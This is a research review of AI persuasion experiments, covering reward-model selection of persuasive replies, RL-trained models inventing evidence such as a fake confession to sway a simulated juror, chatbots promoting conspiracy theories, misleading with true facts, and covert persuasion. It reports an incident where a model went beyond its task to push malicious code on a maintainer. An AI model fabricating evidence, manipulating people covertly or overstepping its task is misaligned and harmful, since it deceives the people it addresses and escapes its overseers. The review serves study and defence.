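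This kind of penalty requires a list of the relevant facts and a way to estimate what the listener believes about each. A seller could provide that for a house or a phone, but people may not agree on what the list should contain for a disputed political claim.

Any penalty for false claims also depends on the developer's willingness to use it. Baidu used one, but a propagandist would leave it out.

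### Training a model to spot its own fabrications

If the model fabricated some claims by mistake, teaching it to recognise fabrications might have helped. Wei and colleagues added a second task to the reinforcement learning, in which the model had to decide whether a statement matched the evidence. The fabricated claims averaged about 10 words and the real items of evidence about 33, so a model could have learned to judge by length. To prevent this, the researchers added false statements made by changing one detail of a real item, and true statements made by rewording a real item.

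The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications but continued to produce them. After 100 steps, they used almost as many misaligned tactics per case as models without the extra training. Models trained with the penalty used far fewer misaligned tactics but did not get much better at spotting fabrications.

The reason is that the two tasks had separate rewards. The model was rewarded for labelling an invented letter as false when asked about it, and for using an invented letter when arguing a case. The extra training could have turned some unrecognised errors into knowing deception, although the researchers did not test for this. A fabrication detector would be more useful as a filter that blocks false drafts, or as part of the reward.

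### Small models, simulated jurors and automated judges

All the trained models in these experiments are small. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of their work with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but that model is also far smaller than leading models. A more capable model might find honest arguments that work as well as invented evidence, or it might invent evidence that is harder to detect. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model considerably more persuasive, but still less persuasive than leading models. Someone who wanted the most persuasive text might therefore do better with a large model that had no special training, and these experiments provide little evidence about how truthful that text would be.

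The simulated juror is a bigger concern. Wei and colleagues told it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Cheng and colleagues note that people depart from this rule in systematic ways. Some people, for example, give too much weight to what they believed already. A simple model of such a person is

new belief = c × old belief + (1 - c) × Bayesian belief,

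where c measures how conservative the person is. If c is 0.5, the old belief is 10% and Bayes' rule gives 90%, the person ends up at 50%. An invented confession would then earn the prosecutor half as much, and the 0.3 penalty would have more force. People who already favour a conclusion might instead accept weak evidence for it too readily.

More realistic simulations would give better estimates of the danger, but they could also produce better persuaders. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker. These models shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian decision-makers, even when the target was GPT-5-mini, which they had not been trained to persuade.

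The simulated juror's credulity probably inflated the rise from one fabrication to more than six, since real readers can look things up and may punish a lie they discover. But simulation is unlikely to explain the whole problem, because the UK AI Security Institute also found that accuracy fell in its experiments with human participants.

The counts rely on automated judgement. In the Old Bailey experiment, a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, identified the misaligned tactics and supplied the penalties. A prosecutor trained with the penalty could therefore have learned to avoid wording that this model flags without becoming correspondingly more honest. As a check, doctoral students in computer science reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them, though reviewing verdicts already given tends to raise agreement. Two of the four model versions in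 the sample had trained with the penalty, which offers some reassurance that they were not merely avoiding detection. The other two had no reinforcement learning, so the students did not check any transcripts from the models that fabricated the most.

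## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on political persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has trained a reward model on changes in people's political opinions. Using this reward model to choose among a chatbot's possible replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The chatbot also became slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell further when the researchers simply told some models to use facts in their arguments. Most of these results come from conversations, in which a chatbot can keep adding arguments and answering objections, so they apply only partly to tools that rewrite a single text.

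### Measuring a change of opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that AISI ran with several universities between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper gives a total of 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once. The version accepted by the journal *Science* gives the number of different people as 42,357.

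Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for that position, and everyone then rated the position again. The experiments covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. A model's effect is the difference between the average final rating of the people it talked to and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 9 points could mean an average of 59 instead of 50. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

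The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven exchanges on average. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, so most seem to have been reasonably interested.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The reward model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers trained to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a participant's opinion would move. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew the size of that movement. They then used best-of-k selection at every turn, in which the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest predicted effect.

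With this help, the effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the third experiment. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gained an average of 2.3 points on a base of 7.3. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

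A simple formula shows why similarity matters. If the scores and the true effects of the drafts both follow bell curves, the expected gain from one choice is

gain = ρ × σ × m,

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects, σ is the standard deviation of those effects among the drafts, and m depends on the number of drafts. For 12 drafts m is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore adds only about 15% to the gain, while halving the variation among the drafts cuts the gain in half.

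The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Adobe's researchers used a similar method to write memorable advertisements and reported a large gain, as scored by software. In the Institute's experiment, which used human participants, imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, so the chatbot's messages in them contain little worth copying.

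### Who could copy the method

Many small open models can run on a laptop without any company's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use the method to build persuasive chatbots that lack the safeguards of commercial models. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

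In the experiment, fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations did not detectably make it more persuasive. The gain came from the reward model that scored its drafts, a large proprietary model that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who copied this design would have to send every draft to OpenAI, which could notice and cut off access. An open model could perhaps do the scoring instead, but the researchers did not try one.

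The training data would also be expensive. At £12 an hour, the rate AISI paid in later experiments, participants' time for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, not counting the surveys. A government, company or well-funded campaign could afford that, but a small group of activists probably could not. AISI does not release the conversations. One reason it gives for this in its later experiments is that transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasion model. Withholding the conversations is a real obstacle to misuse. The Adobe team removed the same obstacle for memorability by publishing its data.

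However, a misuser may not need the method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points without any extra training for persuasion, more than the small model achieved with the reward model's help. For someone who can get a leading commercial model to cooperate, the small model's main advantage would be that no company can monitor it or make it refuse.

### Facts and personal profiles

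In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less effective than the basic instruction.

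Conversations tended to be more persuasive when the instruction produced more checkable claims, with each additional claim associated with an extra 0.30 points. This doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasion, because an instruction to use facts also changes a model's tone and choice of argument.

Extra claims also explain little of the 2.3-point gain from the reward model. With it, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points. The reward model had presumably learned something else as well, such as which arguments to use or how to phrase them.

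Using personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, much less than the public debate about "microtargeting" suggests. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the model's instructions. They also trained chatbots and the reward model on personal data, including age, gender, education, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

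This result may understate the value of personalization for single messages. People soon reveal what they care about in a conversation, so a profile gives the chatbot little extra information. A tool that writes one message cannot gather information this way. The profiles also came from a short survey, and a platform with years of browsing history would have far more data. Still, the result suggests that someone could do most of the harm with a message that works on people in general.

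### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. These messages all came from one model, so the comparison is less informative about the ratings of other models' claims.

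The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses Llama's replies | +2.32* | -2.22* |
| Llama imitates persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89* |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces August 2024 version | +3.50* | -12.53* |
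| Largest Llama model told to fabricate information | -0.73 | -2.51* |

Using the reward model made the chatbot less accurate, but the drop was small compared with the surge in fabricated claims in the Old Bailey experiment. One likely reason is that AISI only selected among drafts, which did not train the chatbot to write more false claims. Real participants may also have rewarded fabricated claims less than the simulated juror did.

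The instruction to use high-quality facts and evidence reduced accuracy more in some models. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Multiplying these averages gives roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation under this instruction and two under the others. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

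A user who asks for an argument full of good evidence could get one with many errors. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) suggests that a model making many claims may run out of accurate facts it can reliably produce and turn to weaker claims. If so, the falsehoods would result from the number of claims, and limiting that number might improve accuracy even without a fact-checker.

Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction, training and personalisation used. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained about 22 claims each, 30% of which were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16% of which were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per selected conversation, compared with about one in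 the average conversation.

### Does lying help?

The last row of the table comes from a test in which the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. Across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

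The direct test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either the model mostly did not follow the instruction or its ordinary arguments already contained many errors. With such a small difference in accuracy, the experiment could not have detected much difference in persuasion. It does not show how people would respond to a model that lied freely and well, like the prosecutor that invented a confession.

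AISI's later experiments provide better evidence on this point. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. If this holds generally, false claims persuade no better than accurate ones, but someone willing to make claims up can always produce more.

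### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, the persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot.

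The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online survey panel, people who had finished in roughly the top 10% of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the table, the effect is the change in agreement compared with a conversation about a non-political subject.

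| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions using a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about a point, which could be due to chance.

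Speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6).

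The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. But they changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

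The chat's rules probably added to the AI's advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would not face those limits and might match the AI in a single conversation, but could not hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Petitions and donations

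AISI's researchers have also measured what people do after talking to a chatbot. In the petition experiments described earlier, which had 14,779 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The second increase was from about 21% to 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026). To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

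The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade participants, though the researchers told participants afterwards. The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while the change in opinions came mostly from people who did not. A campaign may therefore be able to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion.

The donation experiment compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After their conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

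Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most canvassers are also probably not used to typing to strangers. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain, but it involves small sums that participants had only just received.

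### How long the effects last

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the later experiments, 2,782 people rated the same political positions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

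A single conversation of about 14 minutes still had an effect of 1.9 points after most of a year, which is notable. But an effect of this size suggests that someone who wanted to change opinions lastingly would have to reach people repeatedly, and none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Outside experiments, it may be hard to reach people even once. AISI paid its participants, and few people would choose to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. When AISI published the first set of results in *Science* in December 2025, it said there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to this technology, so its effects should be visible if it works as well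 in practice as in experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's advantage over professionals extends beyond the lab.

The absence of visible effects is good evidence that chatbots are not yet transforming public opinion. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because so many other things influence an election that a lasting shift of a point or two among the people a campaign reached would be very hard to detect.

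AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce material in many languages. It also describes an incident during AISI's testing in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These cases show that people use AI for influence and that a model can attempt it unprompted, but not how often such attempts succeed.

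### A single text instead of a conversation

In two of the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9. Conversations with the same models had effects that were 2.9 and 3.6 points larger. These are the most useful figures for judging text optimisers, and they show that a short text by an ordinary model can have about two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, at least immediately afterwards.

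The conversation may have an advantage partly because it contains more text. In the contest with debaters, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and had an effect of nearly 14 points. With the limits on speed and length, it wrote about 350 words and had an effect of just under 10. The 200-word messages fit this pattern, although they came from older models and covered different issues. A longer article might close some of the gap if people read to the end.

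None of the published comparisons measures how much the reward model would add to the persuasiveness of a single text. The researchers used it only in conversations, where it made about seven choices, each based on the participant's responses so far. A text optimiser chooses only once, without any response from the reader, so the gain could be smaller. But whole texts may differ from one another more than single replies do, which would make choosing among them more useful.

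Making many claims probably also makes articles, leaflets and long posts more persuasive, and probably carries the same risk that some of the claims will be false. A headline or a one-line advertisement has little room for this approach. A reminder about evening walks can fit only one claim, so a tool built to increase its effect cannot add evidence and has to strengthen that claim, for example by changing "may help" to "helps". In short texts, checking the strength of each claim may therefore matter more than limiting the number of claims.

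Other results depend on the conversation itself. The AI beat the debaters in live chats, where people had to compose each message on the spot and the AI could write far more. An AI-written leaflet does not have these advantages over one that a skilled writer spent a week on. The petition and donation results also come only from conversations, in which a chatbot can ask for a commitment and respond to hesitation. The one-month follow-up covered only people who had talked to GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether the effect of reading a single message fades faster.

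## Conspiracy theories and the instruction to be accurate

Most of the positions in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments were matters of opinion, so they could not show whether it is harder to persuade people of a false conclusion than a true one. Later experiments on conspiracy theories tested this more directly. Researchers took a method that used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories, reversed the chatbot's instructions, and found that it could talk people into them about as well. When they told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories but no worse at debunking them.

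### The same method in both directions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with an OpenAI model instructed to answer that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a version that people can use on themselves or to settle an argument.

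*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested the reverse with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination, and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed both chatbots to invent evidence.

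The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained so that it rarely refused requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added an instruction to be accurate. The fourth compared four newer models. Participants typically sent four or five messages and wrote about 120 words in total, while the chatbots wrote between 820 and 2,580 words on average.

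Nobody trained these chatbots on changes in belief, so they are not text optimisers. But the experiments are the most direct test so far of how easily someone can switch a persuasive system from correcting false beliefs to promoting them, and the switch required only different written instructions.

### Changes in belief and trust

In the first two experiments, the chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. The paper's comparisons between experiments imply that the retrained model raised belief by about 14 points when it promoted a theory, and the standard model by about 12. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards therefore did little to protect participants.

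The experiments had no group that skipped the persuasion, so the symmetry between promotion and debunking is less certain than it looks. If merely discussing a theory made people two points more sceptical, promotion would be two points stronger than it appeared and debunking two points weaker. The gap between the two groups, which was more than 20 points, would be the same either way. Debunking also produced very large changes, such as 40 points or more, more often than promotion did, which the averages do not show.

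The choice of participants may explain why the truth had no clear advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbots were only about one percentage point more successful when arguing for the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to mislead. The conspiracy experiments excluded anyone that sure, so promoting a conspiracy theory would probably work less well on someone convinced that the Moon landings happened.

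Participants did not seem to notice that the promoting chatbot was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking group rated the debunking chatbot's, and found it more informative and collaborative. They also ended up with more trust in AI. One possible reason is that the chatbot was building on a suspicion they already had, which is more pleasant than hearing that the suspicion is unfounded.

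Jones and colleagues found a similar failure to learn from bad advice. In one experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong on four questions in a row talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they had been confident about. A chatbot that had been right all four times did so with 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. People trusted the accurate chatbot more only when they were told the correct answer after each question. The chatbot that had been wrong then persuaded 21%, and the one that had been right persuaded 67%.

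### Corrections and imagined posts

After the conversation, everyone in the promotion group read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. It rebutted the first chatbot's false claims one by one. On average, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

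This shows that the new belief was not yet firmly fixed, but few victims of a real campaign would get a correction as good as this one, which came within minutes from a system that had the exact text each person had read. The notice also told participants that the first chatbot had probably misled them, and some may have lowered their ratings because they could tell the researchers expected it. Nobody has tested whether a correction a month later would work as well.

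The fourth experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers combined the two measures as

score = (stance - 50) × likelihood of sharing,

with the likelihood expressed as a fraction. A post with a stance of 80 that its writer is 60% likely to share scores 30 × 0.6 = 18. A sceptical post with a stance of 20 and the same likelihood scores -18.

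Debunking moved these scores strongly towards scepticism, while promotion had little effect. People who had become more inclined to believe a theory apparently did not become much more willing to argue for it in public, perhaps because they feared looking foolish. Dash and colleagues likewise found that rewording a false campaign's messages did not make people more willing to share them. If real behaviour is similar, someone promoting a conspiracy theory could not rely on converts to spread it and would have to reach most people directly. Private belief can still do harm, such as when it leads someone to refuse a vaccine.

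### The effect of an accuracy instruction

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the chatbot's permission to invent evidence and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". Promoting a conspiracy theory then raised belief in it by only 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.9), while debunking one still lowered belief by 11.2 points (9.0 to 13.5).

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of the promotion group's conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory. It often began by arguing for the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, more than the average for deliberate debunking.

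The chatbot was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. If the overall average was 4.8 points and 15% of conversations averaged -14.4, the rest must have averaged about 8. Costello and colleagues describe this as a 67% reduction compared with the standard model and a 58% reduction compared with the retrained one. Those percentages are more likely the share of the effect that remained. A 67% reduction to 8 points would mean that promotion had originally raised belief by 24 points, about twice the effect of debunking, yet the paper describes the two effects as similar. If the percentages are the share that remained, the instruction cut the chatbot's effect when it argued for the theory by about a third, and the conversations in which it switched to arguing against the theory account for nearly half of the total drop.

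The comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. But debunking worked equally well in both, so it is unlikely that the third group was just harder to persuade. The researchers also removed the permission to lie and added the new rule at the same time, so it is unclear how much the rule itself contributed.

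An instruction to be accurate requires someone to decide what is accurate, and in this experiment the chatbot decided. That works tolerably well for the Moon landings, but it is harder for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which several participants chose and which remains in dispute. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of machine honesty, warns that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and that a government could take control of it and use it for propaganda or censorship. The paper therefore favours rules against egregious untruths. Such rules would cover a forged document but probably not the health reminder that left out the word "may".

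### Who can remove the safeguard

The accuracy instruction was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes for it. The operator can edit this prompt, but users normally cannot. An honest health service would have good reason to keep such an instruction. Someone running a disinformation campaign would leave it out, as the researchers did in their other experiments. The instruction therefore guards against unintended inaccuracy, but it protects against deliberate misuse only if someone other than the misuser controls it.

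Even against drift, the instruction to be accurate may stop working if the model is trained further. In the Old Bailey experiment, written guidance against deception lost most of its effect once training rewarded the model for changing the juror's mind. GPT-4o had no such reward in the conspiracy experiments, so its response to the instruction is weak evidence of how a tool would behave if someone kept training it to shift beliefs.

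A developer can instead train the model itself to refuse, and an operator cannot remove this kind of safeguard by editing a prompt. In the fourth experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4 all received instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, which shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

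Refusals may depend more on the subject than on whether the claim is false. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, never conceded in 702 conversations. It made false statements in 96% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer. The questions included whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. A model may recognise a famous conspiracy theory as dangerous and still help to exaggerate a product's benefits.

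Operators can also retrain a model to stop refusing. FAR.AI did this to GPT-4o, which runs only on computers OpenAI controls or approves, and the retrained model promoted conspiracy theories at least as well as the standard version. OpenAI can restrict who retrains its models and inspect how those people use them. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no such control after release. An operator can write any system prompt, retrain the model to comply and run it in private. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that using a reward model can make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

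An accuracy instruction or a refusal in one company's product therefore makes misuse less convenient but doesn't prevent it. The amount of protection depends on how much better the guarded models are than the best unguarded ones. For conspiracy theories, the difference may not be large, since a version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was already effective.

### Does a false conclusion need false facts?

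These results seem to conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. That finding implies that forbidding fabrication should not make a model less persuasive. One explanation is that many true facts supported the policies in the Institute's study, whereas few may support a false theory.

A simple model makes the idea testable. Suppose a conversation has room for N claims, the chatbot knows T true ones that support its side, and true and false claims are equally persuasive. Lying then adds

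gain = v × (N - T) when T is less than N, and nothing otherwise,

where v is the persuasive value of one claim. If a conversation has room for 15 claims, a policy with 40 good facts behind it gains nothing from fabrication. A conspiracy theory with nine gains the value of six more claims.

Some of the evidence fits. When the chatbots were free to lie, those promoting conspiracy theories made less accurate claims than those debunking them. The difference almost disappeared under the accuracy instruction. The table shows the average accuracy of their claims, scored out of 100 by an AI fact-checker with web access. The last column covers the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims.

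| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy, debunking | Accuracy, promoting | Rise in belief, most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained not to refuse | 79 | 70 | 13.4 points |
| Standard | 89 | 77 | 9.7 points |
| Told to be accurate | 91 | 90 | 8.2 points |

The conversations in which the chatbot changed sides fit too, since it seems to have run into facts that contradicted its original position. Jones and colleagues saw the same thing with a claim that no true fact supports. One of their questions was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but some chatbots had to argue for day 5, and they conceded in 54% of those conversations. Across the study, chatbots conceded in 8% of conversations in which they defended a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 in which they defended the truth. But they never conceded on 11 of the 30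 questions, so some falsehoods are much harder to defend than others.

Other evidence suggests that scarcity is only part of the answer. With the retrained model, the most accurate quarter of promotion conversations raised belief by 13.4 points, about as much as the average conversation. If promotion depended on false claims, these conversations should have raised belief much less. But they may have involved theories with more truth behind them, which would be easier to promote accurately.

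The size of the drop is also hard to explain by a shortage of claims. In the Institute's political conversations, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a fall from 12 points to 8 would require the loss of about 13 claims, but a conversation typically contained only 10 to 20 supporting the chatbot's side. The rate may be higher for conspiracy theories. A few invented claims, such as a leaked memo that seemed to settle the question, may also have accounted for much of the persuasion, or the instruction may have made the chatbot more cautious in tone.

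The two findings are therefore compatible, but the data only partly support the scarcity explanation. The Institute's test of fabrication was weak. Researchers could run a better experiment by rating in advance how much true evidence supports each claim, then randomly allowing or forbidding fabrication. If the scarcity explanation is right, permission to fabricate should help most for claims with the least true evidence.

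### Misleading with true facts

A writer instructed to be accurate can still choose true facts that create a false impression, a practice psychologists call paltering. The evening-walk example included the line "People who walk after dinner often report sleeping better." It would pass a fact-check, but many readers will conclude that walking causes better sleep.

Costello and colleagues think their chatbot did something similar when they told it to be accurate. It still raised belief by about 8 points when it argued for a theory, and its claims were as accurate as the debunking chatbot's. This is the best evidence from human participants that mostly true claims can promote a false belief. It doesn't prove that true claims alone did so, because a chatbot with an average accuracy of 90 could still make an occasional false claim at an important point.

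Fixing the facts in advance isolates slanting more cleanly. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. The models wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another in the role of an organisation with a goal, such as enrolling families in a health insurance plan. The instructions did not tell them to mislead anyone.

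The models included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts when they had a goal, compared with 99.6% when neutral, but they changed the order and the wording. A favourable fact became about 11 percentage points more likely to come before an unfavourable one. On a scale from -1 to 1, the wording moved 0.2 points towards the organisation's goal, as if one statement in five had gone from neutral to slanted. In the insurance example, a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". A check that every fact was present and correct would have missed these changes.

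In *JANUS*, two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. They found the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time among the pairs the software rated most slanted, compared with 14% among the least slanted. That supports the software's measure of slant. *JANUS* held the facts constant, but it did not measure whether the slant changed readers' beliefs or decisions. The conspiracy experiments did measure belief, but they did not hold the facts constant, so the size of the effect on readers is still unknown.

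Models that are free to lie seem to rarely rely on paltering alone. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Misleading statements were associated with more successful persuasion, but the people who labelled them often disagreed about which statements were misleading. This makes it hard to penalise paltering automatically, since doing so requires a reliable detector.

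A more specific instruction can reduce the slant. Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to cover every fact and not to "soften or amplify" any benefit, cost or risk. This cut the slant in wording by nearly two thirds, although both models kept their goals.

A warning can also help readers without anyone having to identify a false claim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version also named the position the AI was instructed to promote. Readers who know that position can look for facts on the other side, even if everything in the message is true.

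## Covert persuasion outside the laboratory

A warning that a chatbot is taking sides helps people only if they receive it, and a covert persuader won't provide one. The best study of covert persuasion in everyday use found that a chatbot with a hidden political aim barely changed its users' opinions over eight weeks. An undisclosed experiment on Reddit reported much larger effects, but its results are hard to interpret. Governments have used AI in influence operations, mostly as a writing tool. There is little public evidence that any of them has used readers' responses to tune its wording.

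### An assistant with a hidden aim

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The behaviour was so blatant that it soon made the news. A company could be more discreet by having its chatbot favour one side of an issue only when that issue came up naturally. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that would work.

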